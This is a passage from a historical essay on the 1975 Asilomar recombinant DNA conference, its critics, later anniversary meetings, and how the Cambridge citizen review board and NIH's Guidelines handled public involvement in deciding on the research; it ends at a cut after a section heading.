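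Science for the People thought laboratory workers were in the most danger, and it cited figures from the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Despite special containment, those laboratories recorded 423 infections and three deaths in twenty-five years. They handled organisms chosen because they cause disease, so the figures are weak evidence of how dangerous a weakened *E. coli* would be, but they do show that workers can be infected despite containment.

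The same article claimed that the research directors had consulted no experts in epidemiology, public health or microbial ecology. This was an exaggeration, since Ephraim Anderson had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, Stanley Falkow had medical training, and the head of environmental control at the National Cancer Institute attended. But Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also noticed that ecologists "with a global point of view" were missing. The complaint about the workers themselves was accurate. Fredrickson's list of participants contains no technician and no union official, and he notes that nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Even the junior scientists hardly took part. Brenner recalled that "pretty old people" did the real talking while the graduate students kept quiet.

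The scientists were at risk too. When Berg went to NIH in 1971 to ask virologists about his experiment, he visited laboratories named in memory of researchers who had died of infections they caught at work. But a biologist who pipettes her own cultures has chosen that risk and gets the credit if the experiment works, unlike the person who washes her glassware or lives downstairs.

Fredrickson's sources agree that Berg did invite Beckwith, one of his strongest critics, but Beckwith did not come. It is unclear whether Berg also invited Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who signed the open letter, but King thought the meeting would have been "a set-up", with a single left-winger among about 150 participants. He had a point about the numbers, but by staying away the signers left nobody to argue for their letter when the participants ignored it.

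NIH already had a partial model for involving the public in 1975, which weakens the more serious defence that nobody then knew how to include them in a decision like this one. From 1966, institutions that received its money had to have a local board approve experiments on patients, and before long each board needed at least one member from outside the institution. NIH later imposed a similar requirement on recombinant DNA work. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who served on the Cambridge review board, listed other possibilities in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), his history of the controversy. The organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, invited papers openly, and approached environmental groups and bodies concerned with occupational health. He admitted that they might have lost control of the issues as a result. These would have been ordinary steps, and most could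 have been taken during the seven-month moratorium.

The critics also overlooked some of the people affected. Science for the People argued that the benefits would be worth as much in twenty-five years as in twenty, which may be true for a society but not for a patient who dies in year twenty-two. People with haemophilia or diabetes were not at Asilomar either, and they might have wanted the work to go faster, so the argument for including those affected does not show that they would have voted for delay.

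### What the agenda left out

The pressure to narrow the discussion began before Asilomar had an agenda. In the summer of 1971 Berg described his planned experiments at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, and about eighty people stayed to argue until midnight. Cobb quotes the journalist John Lear's account, in which the young Europeans, with Hitler in mind, wanted to talk about the engineering of human beings and the control of behaviour. Berg would rather have talked about health hazards, but "he couldn't get a word in edgewise". At Asilomar he and his colleagues set a programme about health hazards.

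In his opening remarks, David Baltimore said that the meeting was not designed to deal with biological warfare, although he thought that the subject was very serious and that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology" for it. He seems to have been responding to the plasmid working group. Its report, finished on the eve of the conference, described military use as perhaps the greatest potential hazard and called for an international treaty to prohibit it.

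The matter came up again on the last morning. Susan Wright, a historian of science who had helped start the public controversy at the University of Michigan, listened to the tapes, and Cobb summarises what she found. Some participants kept trying to insert a sentence saying that certain experiments were too dangerous for anyone to do under any circumstances, but Berg and Baltimore resisted. When asked why the organisers had dropped the plasmid group's passage on weapons, Baltimore said they had done so deliberately. Participants were split, and some saw the issue as a philosophical one about "rights of free inquiry". Berg then proposed saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment "available today", and nearly everyone accepted this compromise. The sentence no longer mentioned weapons, and it left open whether better containment might make the experiments acceptable.

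The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, came into force a month after the conference, and a US arms control official told Baltimore that it already covered new ones. A sentence from 150 biologists would therefore have added little to the law. It would also hardly have stopped the Soviet Union, which had begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA before the meeting. Five Soviet scientists endorsed the consensus at the meeting, though this is no evidence that they knew of the programme. The omission matters more as a sign of how the organisers handled disagreement, because they pushed for a vote on containment, where opinion was also split.

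The conference also left out the genetic alteration of human beings. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the focus in 1975 was "on the means, not the ends". Not everyone outside the conference had accepted this narrow focus. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the German and American debates, describes a letter to Berg from Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent just before the conference, which reminded him that Watson and others had been urging the public to discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering since the early 1970s. After the conference, arguments about escaped bacteria and laboratory regulation replaced human genetic alteration at the centre of the debate.

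Berg answered this criticism in essays decades later. He argued that gene therapy and its dilemmas had still been far in the future, that the conference dealt with the hazard scientists had raised, and that other issues could wait until they were close enough to assess. He also doubted that a meeting could reach any agreement on questions that divide people by religion and deep moral conviction. The leaders who returned to Asilomar in 2000 had said much the same.

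This is a fair reply on human genetic alteration. In February 1990, fifteen years after the conference, NIH's advisory committee was still only considering whether to extend an experiment that put a marker gene into patients as part of research on cancer treatments. The reply is poor on weapons, which Baltimore had called a serious issue, and on commercial use, since Stanford had already applied for a patent. Leaving out commercial use soon had consequences. The NIH Guidelines did not cover private companies, and at a National Academy forum in March 1977 an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union called them ludicrous as protection for workers in industry.

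If a narrow agenda made agreement possible, as Berg argues, then the participants agreed only on what precautions would make most of these experiments safe enough. They had not agreed that society should want the experiments, because they had not discussed that question.

### Turning a political choice into a technical one

Scholars have developed this last point into the most influential criticism of Asilomar. Krimsky's list of the conference's limitations included who was invited, how the decision was made, how the organisers controlled dissent and what he called the boundaries of discourse. Wright went further in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that by defining the problem as the escape of dangerous organisms, the scientists had made it one they could solve themselves, with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. Objections on other grounds then seemed irrelevant. Krimsky and Wright both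 took part in the controversy as critics, but their histories are useful for the documents and tapes they bring to light, even to readers who disagree with their conclusions.

Researchers often justified work on tumour viruses by the hope of a cure for cancer. In a submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics replied that exposure to chemicals caused most cancers, so it made more sense to clean up the environment and change people's eating and smoking habits. They reported that Baltimore had answered at NIH's public hearings that habits are hard to change and scientists should therefore study the viruses. Virology cannot settle that dispute, which is about where to spend public money and whether to regulate factories or fund laboratories. Asilomar, a conference about containment levels, had no place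 to raise it.

The wording of the *Summary Statement* also provides some evidence. *CRISPR as agent*, a study of metaphors in genetics, counts nine uses of "construct", "create" and related words in it, and interprets them as portraying scientists as the people who make the new organisms and control them. However, biologists use "construct" all the time, so the count alone does not prove much.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, published the best-known version of the argument in 2015 with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha. "CRISPR Democracy", whose title refers to a method of editing genes at chosen places, objects to the common story that science runs ahead while law and ethics struggle to catch up. If people accept this story, scientists get to announce when a problem has arrived and what sort of problem it is, and everyone else can only react. The paper also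 points out that the 1975 framework assumed engineered organisms would stay inside laboratories, so it offered little help in later disputes over crops planted in open fields.

In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that Asilomar's legacy lies much more in its approach to self-regulation than in its particular rules. In an excerpt reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, he argued that this approach may win the public's acquiescence for a while and protect scientists' autonomy, but has ended up producing "reactive distrust". This causal claim is hard to check, because someone who distrusts genetically modified food may be reacting to a seed company or a food scandal, and may never have heard of Asilomar.

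Some of the evidence for the other half of his claim, that the scientists wanted to protect their autonomy, comes from Berg. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and treats the moratorium as a way of building trust in response to that fear. The organisers probably did want to prevent an epidemic, and also to be left alone.

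The best reply to the charge that the agenda was too narrow is that biologists have no special right to decide whether human beings should be redesigned, so a meeting of biologists was right not to try. Critics who complain that scientists decided too much cannot easily complain that they also declined to decide the ethics of gene therapy. This reply would be decisive if the conference had only reported on safety. But its participants approved a sentence saying that "the pause is over", which also decided that the research should go ahead, though they had discussed only its safety. They could have reported that the experiments were safe enough to resume under stated conditions, and kept the pause in place until a public body had decided whether to allow them.

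### The meetings of 2000, 2015 and 2025

Alexander Capron, the law professor who had criticized the scientists in 1975, convened a return meeting at Asilomar in 2000 to discuss the social responsibility of science more broadly. By then even friendly accounts included some of the criticism. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, described the people who gathered in 1975 as "an elite group".

The first real test came with gene editing. In March 2015, after a small meeting in Napa, California, 18 scientists and others published a letter in *Science* that discouraged using CRISPR to make heritable changes in people until there had been open discussion. Berg and Baltimore were among the signers. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* welcomed the letter as following the pattern set at Asilomar forty years earlier. That December Baltimore chaired an international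 summit in Washington, organised by the science academies of the United States, Britain and China. The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable editing until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

The agenda was a clear improvement on 1975. The ethics of altering future generations was now the main subject, and the organisers said openly that scientists could not settle it by themselves. But "CRISPR Democracy" had objected beforehand that scientists were still convening the discussion, choosing its terms and using Asilomar as their model. It argued that the human genome is not the property of science alone. The phrase "broad societal consensus" did not remove the difficulty, because nobody said who would measure the consensus or how. The Berg letter had left a similar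 gap about who would judge when the pause could end. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, a lecture to an NIH audience, still called the 1975 conference a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists.

The organisers of the anniversary meeting in February 2025 knew the criticisms well. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that one of them, the Rice University historian of science Luis Campos, told the audience that people remember 1975 in rival ways, as a model of self-government, a needless interference with research, or an elitist and exclusionary event. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, he and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents for four days. The agenda covered several subjects that the first conference had put aside. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon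 Cain Conference*, a page by a co-organiser, lists biological weapons, the use of engineered organisms outside containment, and the habit of describing biology in economic terms.

A report from the ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, praised the 2025 anniversary meeting for its range of voices, from artists to journalists to Africans, who had been absent in 1975. GMWatch called the event exclusive in its introduction to a report by Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds and attended as one of 50 invited "Next Generation Leaders". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) finds that speakers at the two meetings related to their public in some similar ways. By Hurlbut's standard, the anniversary did better on the subjects it covered than on control, because a small group of academics again decided whom to invite and what to discuss.

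The organisers could also include a wider range of people more easily in 2025, because they had no moratorium to lift and did not need 300 people to agree on a text by noon. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers should not be the only ones with a say. He also doubted that a meeting like the original could happen again. Very few people were doing the work in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and available almost everywhere.

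## How Cambridge put the decision to residents

In the spring of 1976, while NIH was finishing its Guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for work on viruses and recombinant DNA. A university committee decided that the research would be safe there. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, wrote a year later that most people on campus had thought the decision would settle the matter.

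The biology faculty was split, however. Mark Ptashne, a molecular biologist, needed the laboratory for his research. Ruth Hubbard, another Harvard biologist, was sceptical, and so was her husband George Wald, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on vision. Walter Gilbert, who sided with Ptashne and later won a Nobel prize for his work on DNA, remembered the argument lasting through several university meetings before it reached the public. In The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he described one group of his opponents as believing that moving genes between species was "violating God's law in some deep sense". But at the public hearings the opponents talked mostly about accidents, infections, evolution and who had written the rules.

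The city government learned of the laboratory through Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode that includes recordings of the hearings, she had just watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film in which a microbe from space escapes from a supposedly secure government facility. The next day she heard about the laboratory at a meeting at Harvard and told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, ran "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The article claimed that no Harvard official could guarantee the laboratory's safety and that several were convinced some microorganisms would escape. This was less of a scandal than it sounded because, as few readers would have known, NIH expected physical barriers to fail sometimes and relied on weakened bacteria to die outside.

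Vellucci was in his early sixties, had lived in Cambridge all his life and had feuded with Harvard for years. He had once proposed paving Harvard Yard as a parking lot. In the press release announcing the hearings he warned that a tiny microorganism "can be just as destructive as a full scale monster", and he told a television crew that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Time described him as using the controversy to badger an old foe, and he probably was, in part. But many of his relatives washed and sterilised glassware in the university's biology laboratories, as Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who had signed the open letter to Asilomar, remembers, and nobody had invited such workers to the conference.

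### The hearings of June and July

The council voted unanimously to hold a public hearing, which took place on the evenings of 23 June and 7 July and ran past midnight both times. High school students opened the first session with "This Land Is Your Land". Protesters used the slogan "No recombination without representation". NIH happened to issue its Guidelines on the day of the first session, and Maxine Singer brought a copy to Cambridge.

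Vellucci asked the speakers to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room, himself included, did not know what the scientists' abbreviations stood for. He then asked for a 100 per cent guarantee that the experiments carried no risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had produced a known dangerous organism, and that the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street. David Clem, a councillor, asked him what the hell the scientists were going to do if they did produce one. "Don't put it in the sewer," Vellucci called out, and even Ptashne laughed. Clem told Ptashne that he had not answered the question, and he was right, because Ptashne had only explained how unlikely an accident was.

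King's laboratory at MIT worked with salmonella and cholera, and he recalls telling one of the council's hearings that people there poured salmonella down the drain without decontaminating it. "They may be saints over there at Harvard," he said. "In our labs, people get sick." This was one man's testimony about one laboratory, but it raised a problem with any containment rule, which is that tired people have to follow it every day.

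Another councillor, Saundra Graham, was "still wondering why this has been dropped in our laps". She thought something must be terribly wrong if politicians, who were known for crazy decisions, had to settle a dispute among scientists. King answered that whether to go ahead with the research was a matter of social policy, not a scientific dispute. "Whether you use this pipette or that pipette, that's a scientific issue," he said. He argued that the people of Cambridge should decide because they paid the taxes, bore the risk and were supposed to get the benefits.

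King's division is too neat, because whether the research should go ahead depended partly on whether plasmids would spread from K-12 to other gut bacteria, which residents could not settle by voting. Clem had a better approach. He concluded early on that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how NIH had arrived at its rules. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. She said the question was unexpected and off the topic. He replied that it was the fundamental issue, because people with a stake in an activity should not be in charge of both promoting and regulating it.

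Clem had a point about NIH, which paid for much of the research it was now regulating. King went further and compared the Guidelines to safety rules written by the tobacco industry, which was unfair to biologists who had publicised the hazard themselves. Singer, one of the more cautious organisers at Asilomar, told the council she was surprised that people thought she was unconcerned. "I have been concerned, and I continue to be concerned," she said, and called the Guidelines a responsible answer to that concern.

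A councillor who knows no biology can still notice that the people who wrote the rules also want to do the experiments, which gives him a reason not to take the rules on trust. But people with a stake in the outcome sometimes write good rules, so somebody still had to examine the Guidelines to find out whether they were adequate.

Vellucci told the television programme *Nova* that because Nobel laureates disagreed with one another, the decision fell to him as a layman, and he would "have to take the side of those that disagree". This rule would let any distinguished scientist veto research by objecting to it. Combined with his demand for a guarantee, it would have stopped the research permanently.

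Some opponents complained that the hearings favoured Harvard. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter wrote that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides for both meetings. If so, the council had been careless, although King still spoke at length and councillors still asked hostile questions.

### The vote, and how long the pause lasted

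At the end of the second hearing, Vellucci proposed a two-year moratorium on all recombinant DNA work. The council instead voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on only the experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (CERB) to examine the hazards. According to Time, Harvard and MIT agreed to the pause at the council's request, so in practice it was closer to the voluntary pause the Berg letter had called for than the word "ban" suggests.

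Newspapers often described the council's pause as a halt to all recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, but work at the lower containment levels continued at both universities. The Boston chapter of Science for the People reported the narrower scope, and it had no reason to understate the council's action, since its main complaint was that the pause left out too much. The chapter argued that the continuing work might be more dangerous for residents if NIH had misjudged it, because it was done without the barriers of a P3 laboratory. It wanted an immediate national moratorium on all experiments that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, including military and industrial research. The moratorium would last until there were democratic procedures for deciding such questions, a new assessment of the dangers and safer alternative techniques.

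The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, almost exactly as long as the one Berg's committee had requested, though later accounts disagree on its length. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) mentions three months, Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, gives six, and the student paper's summary of June 1977 describes six months that stretched into nine. According to reports from the time, the first three months ran out in early October 1976, while the board was still at work, and the council added three more. The board presented its findings at a special council meeting in January 1977. According to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, Vellucci then asked for another ninety days, lost, and settled for thirty. The moratorium ended in early February, when the council passed its ordinance. *The Biology Business*, an article by a Canadian biologist, dates the board's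 report to 7 February, but this is probably the date of the ordinance.

The pause delayed experiments at MIT, which already had some P3 laboratories ready. Harvard's new P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June, so the final extension made no difference to Harvard, the university Vellucci had set out to fight.

Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that he admired the scientists for holding off. He also thought their willingness to wait had made residents more suspicious, because they took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

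### Sullivan's letter

The council let the city manager, James Sullivan, design the board. He explained his choices in a letter to the councillors on 6 August 1976, which is the clearest record of why the city gave the job to residents (City of Cambridge, 1976).

People had urged Sullivan to consider two other kinds of panel. He rejected one made up of supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He told reporters it would turn into a "debating society", according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The other was a panel of knowledgeable biologists and geneticists. Sullivan wrote that the issue had come before the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that it would be extremely difficult to find qualified ones "who did not have preconceived views on the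 subject".

He therefore chose residents who could approach the question "in an unbiased manner" and put public safety first. He also mentioned the worry that scientists with an interest in the experiments would control them.

King had told the council that the people who bore the risk were entitled to decide, whereas Sullivan argued that residents would be fair. Sullivan's reasoning would have supported a panel of sensible people from another state almost as well, since they too would have had no experiments to protect and would arguably have been less biased than people who lived near the laboratories. Only his remark that the concern was about hazards "to the citizens of Cambridge" gives a reason to choose residents of the city. Both arguments supported appointing the same nine people, so nobody in Cambridge had to choose between them.

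Sullivan appointed these members. (A gap in the surviving copy of his letter hides the fourth name, but Cramer printed the whole list.)

| Member | Position in August 1976 |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale, chairman | Physician; the city's Commissioner of Health and Hospitals |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee; on the board of a family and children's charity |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to the board of directors of Sancta Maria Hospital |
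| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University |
| Daniel Hayes, vice-chairman | Businessman; former mayor and city councillor |
| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer and partner in his own firm |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee |
| John Brusch | Physician, board certified in infectious diseases |
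| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |

Sullivan called the board's members "nine laymen", which was true only in that none of them did biological research. Brusch had specialist training in infections, an expertise that Ephraim Anderson had found scarce on the plasmid panel at Asilomar. Comunale and Hughes worked in public health, and Krimsky was a philosopher of science. LeMessurier's profession largely involved deciding how much risk of collapse is acceptable. The members were capable people with no laboratory of their own to defend, and in that respect the board resembled a good hospital ethics committee more than a random sample of the city.

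Sullivan told the press that he had looked for people "who have participated in Cambridge life". He had not tried to draw a random sample. Two of the nine members had sat on the city council, and none worked as a technician or cleaner in a university laboratory. Asilomar had left out such workers too. The Boston chapter of Science for the People had urged that safety committees include students, technicians, custodians and dishwashers, in a statement that the U.S. House of Representatives later printed. The city's ordinance partly made up for the omission by requiring each institution's biohazards committee to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine.

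### What the board could and could not do

The board's main question, set out in the letter, was whether the P3 research proposed for Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". The board was to review the NIH Guidelines, the methods of physical and biological containment, the ways of checking that laboratories complied, and the procedures for accidents such as fires.

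Critics of Asilomar had complained that its organisers left out weapons, commerce and the alteration of human beings. The board's mandate also excluded these subjects, along with the lower-containment work still going on in the city. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA* (1976) reported that the board was weighing the benefits and costs of the research, but Sullivan had not asked about benefits in his letter. The residents had a similar question about safety to the one the scientists had considered before them. The main differences were that the residents had no stake in the experiments and that their answer would go to elected officials.

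The board could request reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT, see the plans for P3 laboratories, and take questions and opinions from citizens and from state and federal officials. With Sullivan's approval, it could hire scientific consultants. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, but the universities had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted the pause on research to end.

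The city also asked the universities to let the Commissioner of Health and Hospitals attend every meeting of their biohazards committees and to send him the minutes, their local rules and an annual report. Daniel Branton, the biologist who headed Harvard's committee, said he would welcome the commissioner and that a citizens' committee was a proper way to reach a decision. Some of his colleagues were less welcoming. The Harvard Crimson wrote in its review of John Lear's book on the controversy that the confrontation had shocked scientists, who used questionable methods to keep what they called "housewives" from interfering with their work.

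The board could only give advice. It was to report to the commissioner, and the city government would then choose a course of action. Under the original plan, Comunale was both commissioner and chairman of the board, so he would have reported to himself. By January Hayes was chairman and the board had eight members, so Comunale had presumably stepped aside.

The eight who remained could not have licensed or banned a single experiment. Nine councillors, whom the voters could remove, made the decision.

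### A hundred hours

Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took about five. It heard some 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Cambridge Day reports that the members met twice a week for four months, so a typical meeting would have lasted about three hours. They met in the evenings after work, and most of them had never studied the subject.

They also visited the researchers they were judging. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who later helped found Biogen, received them at the university and explained the research planned there. "I think we built a relationship," he says in *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's account of how the biotechnology industry came to Cambridge. A judge would be uneasy if jurors built a relationship with one side, but nobody can tell whether a containment plan is workable without seeing where people will carry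 it out, and the laboratories belonged to the researchers.

In November 1976 the board staged a mock trial, in which scientists argued for and against the research and the members sat as the jury. The format was useful for people without technical training. A lay listener who hears only one expert can only judge whether he sounds convincing, but when a second expert disputes his claim, she can find out which assumption they disagree about. Sullivan had kept advocates off the board because they would have tried to sway its neutral members. The mock trial let them argue their case openly without giving them a vote.

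The rest of the city was arguing too. The universities' researchers set up counters in the street, spoke on the radio and took council representatives to see the laboratories. Supporters and opponents ran rival booths at a market in Kendall Square. The Safety for Cambridge Residents Committee wrote to the local paper that a nuclear accident would at least be "swift and merciful", while death from DNA experiments might be lingering.

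The better opponents argued from evolution. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson in 1976, one of them said that a typical mutation, which changes a single amino acid in a protein, takes about six million years on average to become the norm for a species, whereas biologists could now produce whole new proteins overnight. The six-million-year figure describes how slowly changes spread under natural conditions, so a listener would still need to know whether a given new protein could hurt anyone and whether a bacterium that made it could survive outside the laboratory.

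The contest was probably uneven. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had a more polished argument, and the existing data also supported them. If so, an outsider cannot easily tell how much the polish and the data each contributed to the verdict, and perhaps the members could not either.

The citizen review board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with a few additional precautions, including a weakened EK2 strain for every P3 experiment. Hayes said that the board had taken the extra precautions from the reports of other groups studying the research, which was a modest and sensible way for laypeople to write technical rules. In February 1977 the council unanimously made almost all of the recommendations law. Vellucci, "irascible in defeat", voted for it. In the early 1980s he came to the opening of Biogen's laboratory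 and said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes". Biogen was an early company in an industry that, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), local regulation helped to make possible.

### The board's own argument

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the board's account of its work in May 1977. The members went further than Sullivan had, writing that the pursuit of knowledge, even knowledge that promises great benefits, does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. They thought scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves. They also believed their own work had shown that a mostly lay group could educate itself about a technical matter and reach a fair decision.

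The first of these claims sets a lower standard than Vellucci's, since he wanted a guarantee that nothing could go wrong. The board accepted that something might go wrong, and asked whether people who understood this were willing to go ahead. But if the claim is correct, the research needed the citizens' agreement however accurate the Asilomar estimates were, because estimating a risk correctly does not give anyone permission to impose it.

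One objection is that almost nothing else meets this standard. By King's own testimony, MIT biologists had worked with cholera and salmonella for years without approval from any board of residents. The members could have answered that elected bodies had at least had the chance to change the rules for most established hazards, whereas the hazard from recombinant DNA was new and of unknown size, and the people proposing to create it had themselves called for a pause. That is why Cambridge was right to take up recombinant DNA first, but it also implies that the city should have looked at the cholera work.

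A second difficulty is that only eight citizens were really informed. Cambridge had about 100,000 residents, and most of them had only heard a few slogans or walked past a booth. The Boston chapter of Science for the People wanted every citizen to have a vote. It held that safety procedures had to satisfy only the laboratory staff if they alone were at risk, but that the public had to decide if the public was at risk. A referendum would have met that demand, but tens of thousands of votes would have come from people who had not heard the testimony. The city instead had a few residents study the question and left the decision to elected councillors, who answered to everyone else. Representative governments usually handle complicated questions this way, and it is a reasonable reading of what the board meant by informed citizens, although the phrase suggests something grander.

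The board's members regarded larger questions, such as whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, as beyond their charge, and they wanted a national discussion of them. The scientists at Asilomar had set the same questions aside, but the organisers there had written their own agenda, while the city had given the board its agenda.

Outsiders praised the board's competence. Singer said in March 1977, in a talk that the U.S. House of Representatives reprinted, that the board's "worthy" report must surely quiet doubts about the public's ability to deal intelligently with complex technical issues. Time concluded that the citizens had ignored demagoguery and mastered the subject, and urged Congress to do the same. Both were pleased with the verdict, and they might have judged the same eight people less favorably, after the same hundred hours, if they had opposed the research.

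Krimsky, who later wrote about the experience, called the board a citizen court. Some American officials and scientists were then promoting a "science court", in which scientists from neutral fields would judge technical disputes. In Cambridge, residents judged the evidence that scientists gave as witnesses. Much of what historians know about the board's inner workings comes from Krimsky, who believed in it, so his judgement of how well it worked deserves some caution. But although he was among the sharper critics of Asilomar, he joined the board's unanimous recommendation to let the research proceed, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted a lay panel merely to stop the experiments.

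The best way to state the board's case is to compare the board with a jury. Jurors in a malpractice trial cannot perform the operation, but they listen to surgeons who disagree, judge which account is more consistent, and decide whether the patient was owed better care. Few people think a panel of the defendant's colleagues should decide instead. In Cambridge the experts also disagreed, many had a stake in the answer, and none could yet say how large the danger was. Somebody had to decide anyway, and the board's members thought it should be people who would have to live with the result and had taken the trouble to understand the issue. They also had more time to consider it than the participants at Asilomar, who read and approved their conclusions in a single morning.

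Wald's praise is better evidence than Singer's that the board did its work well, because he was on the losing side. On the night the board reported, he was still explaining why he opposed recombinant DNA research, but he also told Dalton that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself" and had exercised sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the dispute, was also impressed with the board.

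## The case for national rules, and the case for leaving research free

Cambridge's ordinance applied only within the city, but a bacterium that escaped from MIT could have reached Boston as easily as Harvard Square, and Boston residents couldn't vote for the Cambridge council. Patients who might one day need insulin made with recombinant DNA lived all over the country. Someone who thought Asilomar had left out most of the people concerned could say the same of Cambridge, and conclude that a national public body should decide. Some biologists concluded instead that nobody should have needed permission.

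### How NIH wrote the Guidelines

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which drafted the national rules, was at first a technical committee. David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the Berg letter, led the subcommittee that wrote the first version. After the full committee revised it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, critics wrote letters, mostly to complain that the rules were too lax. A second subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist at Evergreen State College, wrote a new draft. In December, at La Jolla, California, the members compared the three versions line by line and voted on each item.

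DeWitt Stetten, the chairman, then telephoned Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, to tell him that the country had its rules. Fredrickson recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Stetten came back with his shoulders drooping and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them."

No law required a hearing, because the director had the authority to issue guidelines to the researchers he funded. Fredrickson had been in the job for only a few months and, by his own account, had barely heard of restriction enzymes. He held the hearing to lower the tension and to prepare a defence against the criticism he expected. His reasons were mostly prudential, but the hearing gave outsiders a chance to object before the rules took effect.

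The hearing took place in Bethesda, Maryland, on 9 and 10 February 1976. Fredrickson's advisory committee already included people from outside biology, and for the hearing he added others from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental groups. Members of the public also testified. Some speakers thought scientists should have to show that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and others thought the draft exaggerated the danger. Fredrickson remembered David Bazelon, a federal judge, saying that "if the public doesn't accept it, it just isn't worth a God-dam". But the public did not choose the advisers, and Fredrickson made the decision with the approval of his superiors in the health department.

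### The director's written reasons

When Fredrickson issued the Guidelines in June, he also published a long explanation of how he had dealt with the objections, and no comparable document had come out of Asilomar.

He accepted some of the criticism. NIH required stricter containment for DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates that make potent toxins, and for DNA from bacteria not known to exchange genes with *E. coli*. Researchers who wanted to use insect DNA first had to breed the insects in the laboratory for ten generations, to reduce the chance that they carried an infectious agent. NIH also recommended that each institution's biohazards committee keep minutes that the public could read.

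Fredrickson turned down other suggestions. Some critics wanted a deadline for replacing *E. coli* with a host that does not live in people, but he thought any new host would raise the same questions, with less knowledge to answer them. Others wanted laboratory staff to give informed consent. The Guidelines instead made the head of each project responsible for telling the staff about the hazards. This is a weaker protection, since a technician who has been warned may still have no way to refuse except to quit.

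Robert Sinsheimer and Bernard Davis disagreed about whether nature keeps a barrier between the genes of bacteria and those of higher organisms. Fredrickson set out both arguments and wrote that "we do not know" which was correct. Anyone who had lost an argument could find out why and challenge the reasoning, which is an advantage of an agency over a conference that has to finish on schedule.

The hearing changed less than this suggests. Fredrickson later wrote that the changes made after it mainly concerned administrative structure. He also did not treat stopping the research as a serious option. Federal law required agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and consider the alternatives before acting. But NIH published its draft study, which discussed refusing to fund the experiments at all, more than two months after the Guidelines came out. It had a reasonable excuse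 for not waiting, since researchers would have continued under the Asilomar rules, which were often looser, until the Guidelines took effect. Even so, NIH conceded in the draft that confidence in the Guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

Opponents could at least go to court. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and a separate suit sought to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the hazard. In the second case the court ruled for the government in March 1978, finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. Under that test, a judge checks whether the agency considered the risks but leaves the agency to decide whether they are acceptable.

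### Rules for people NIH did not pay

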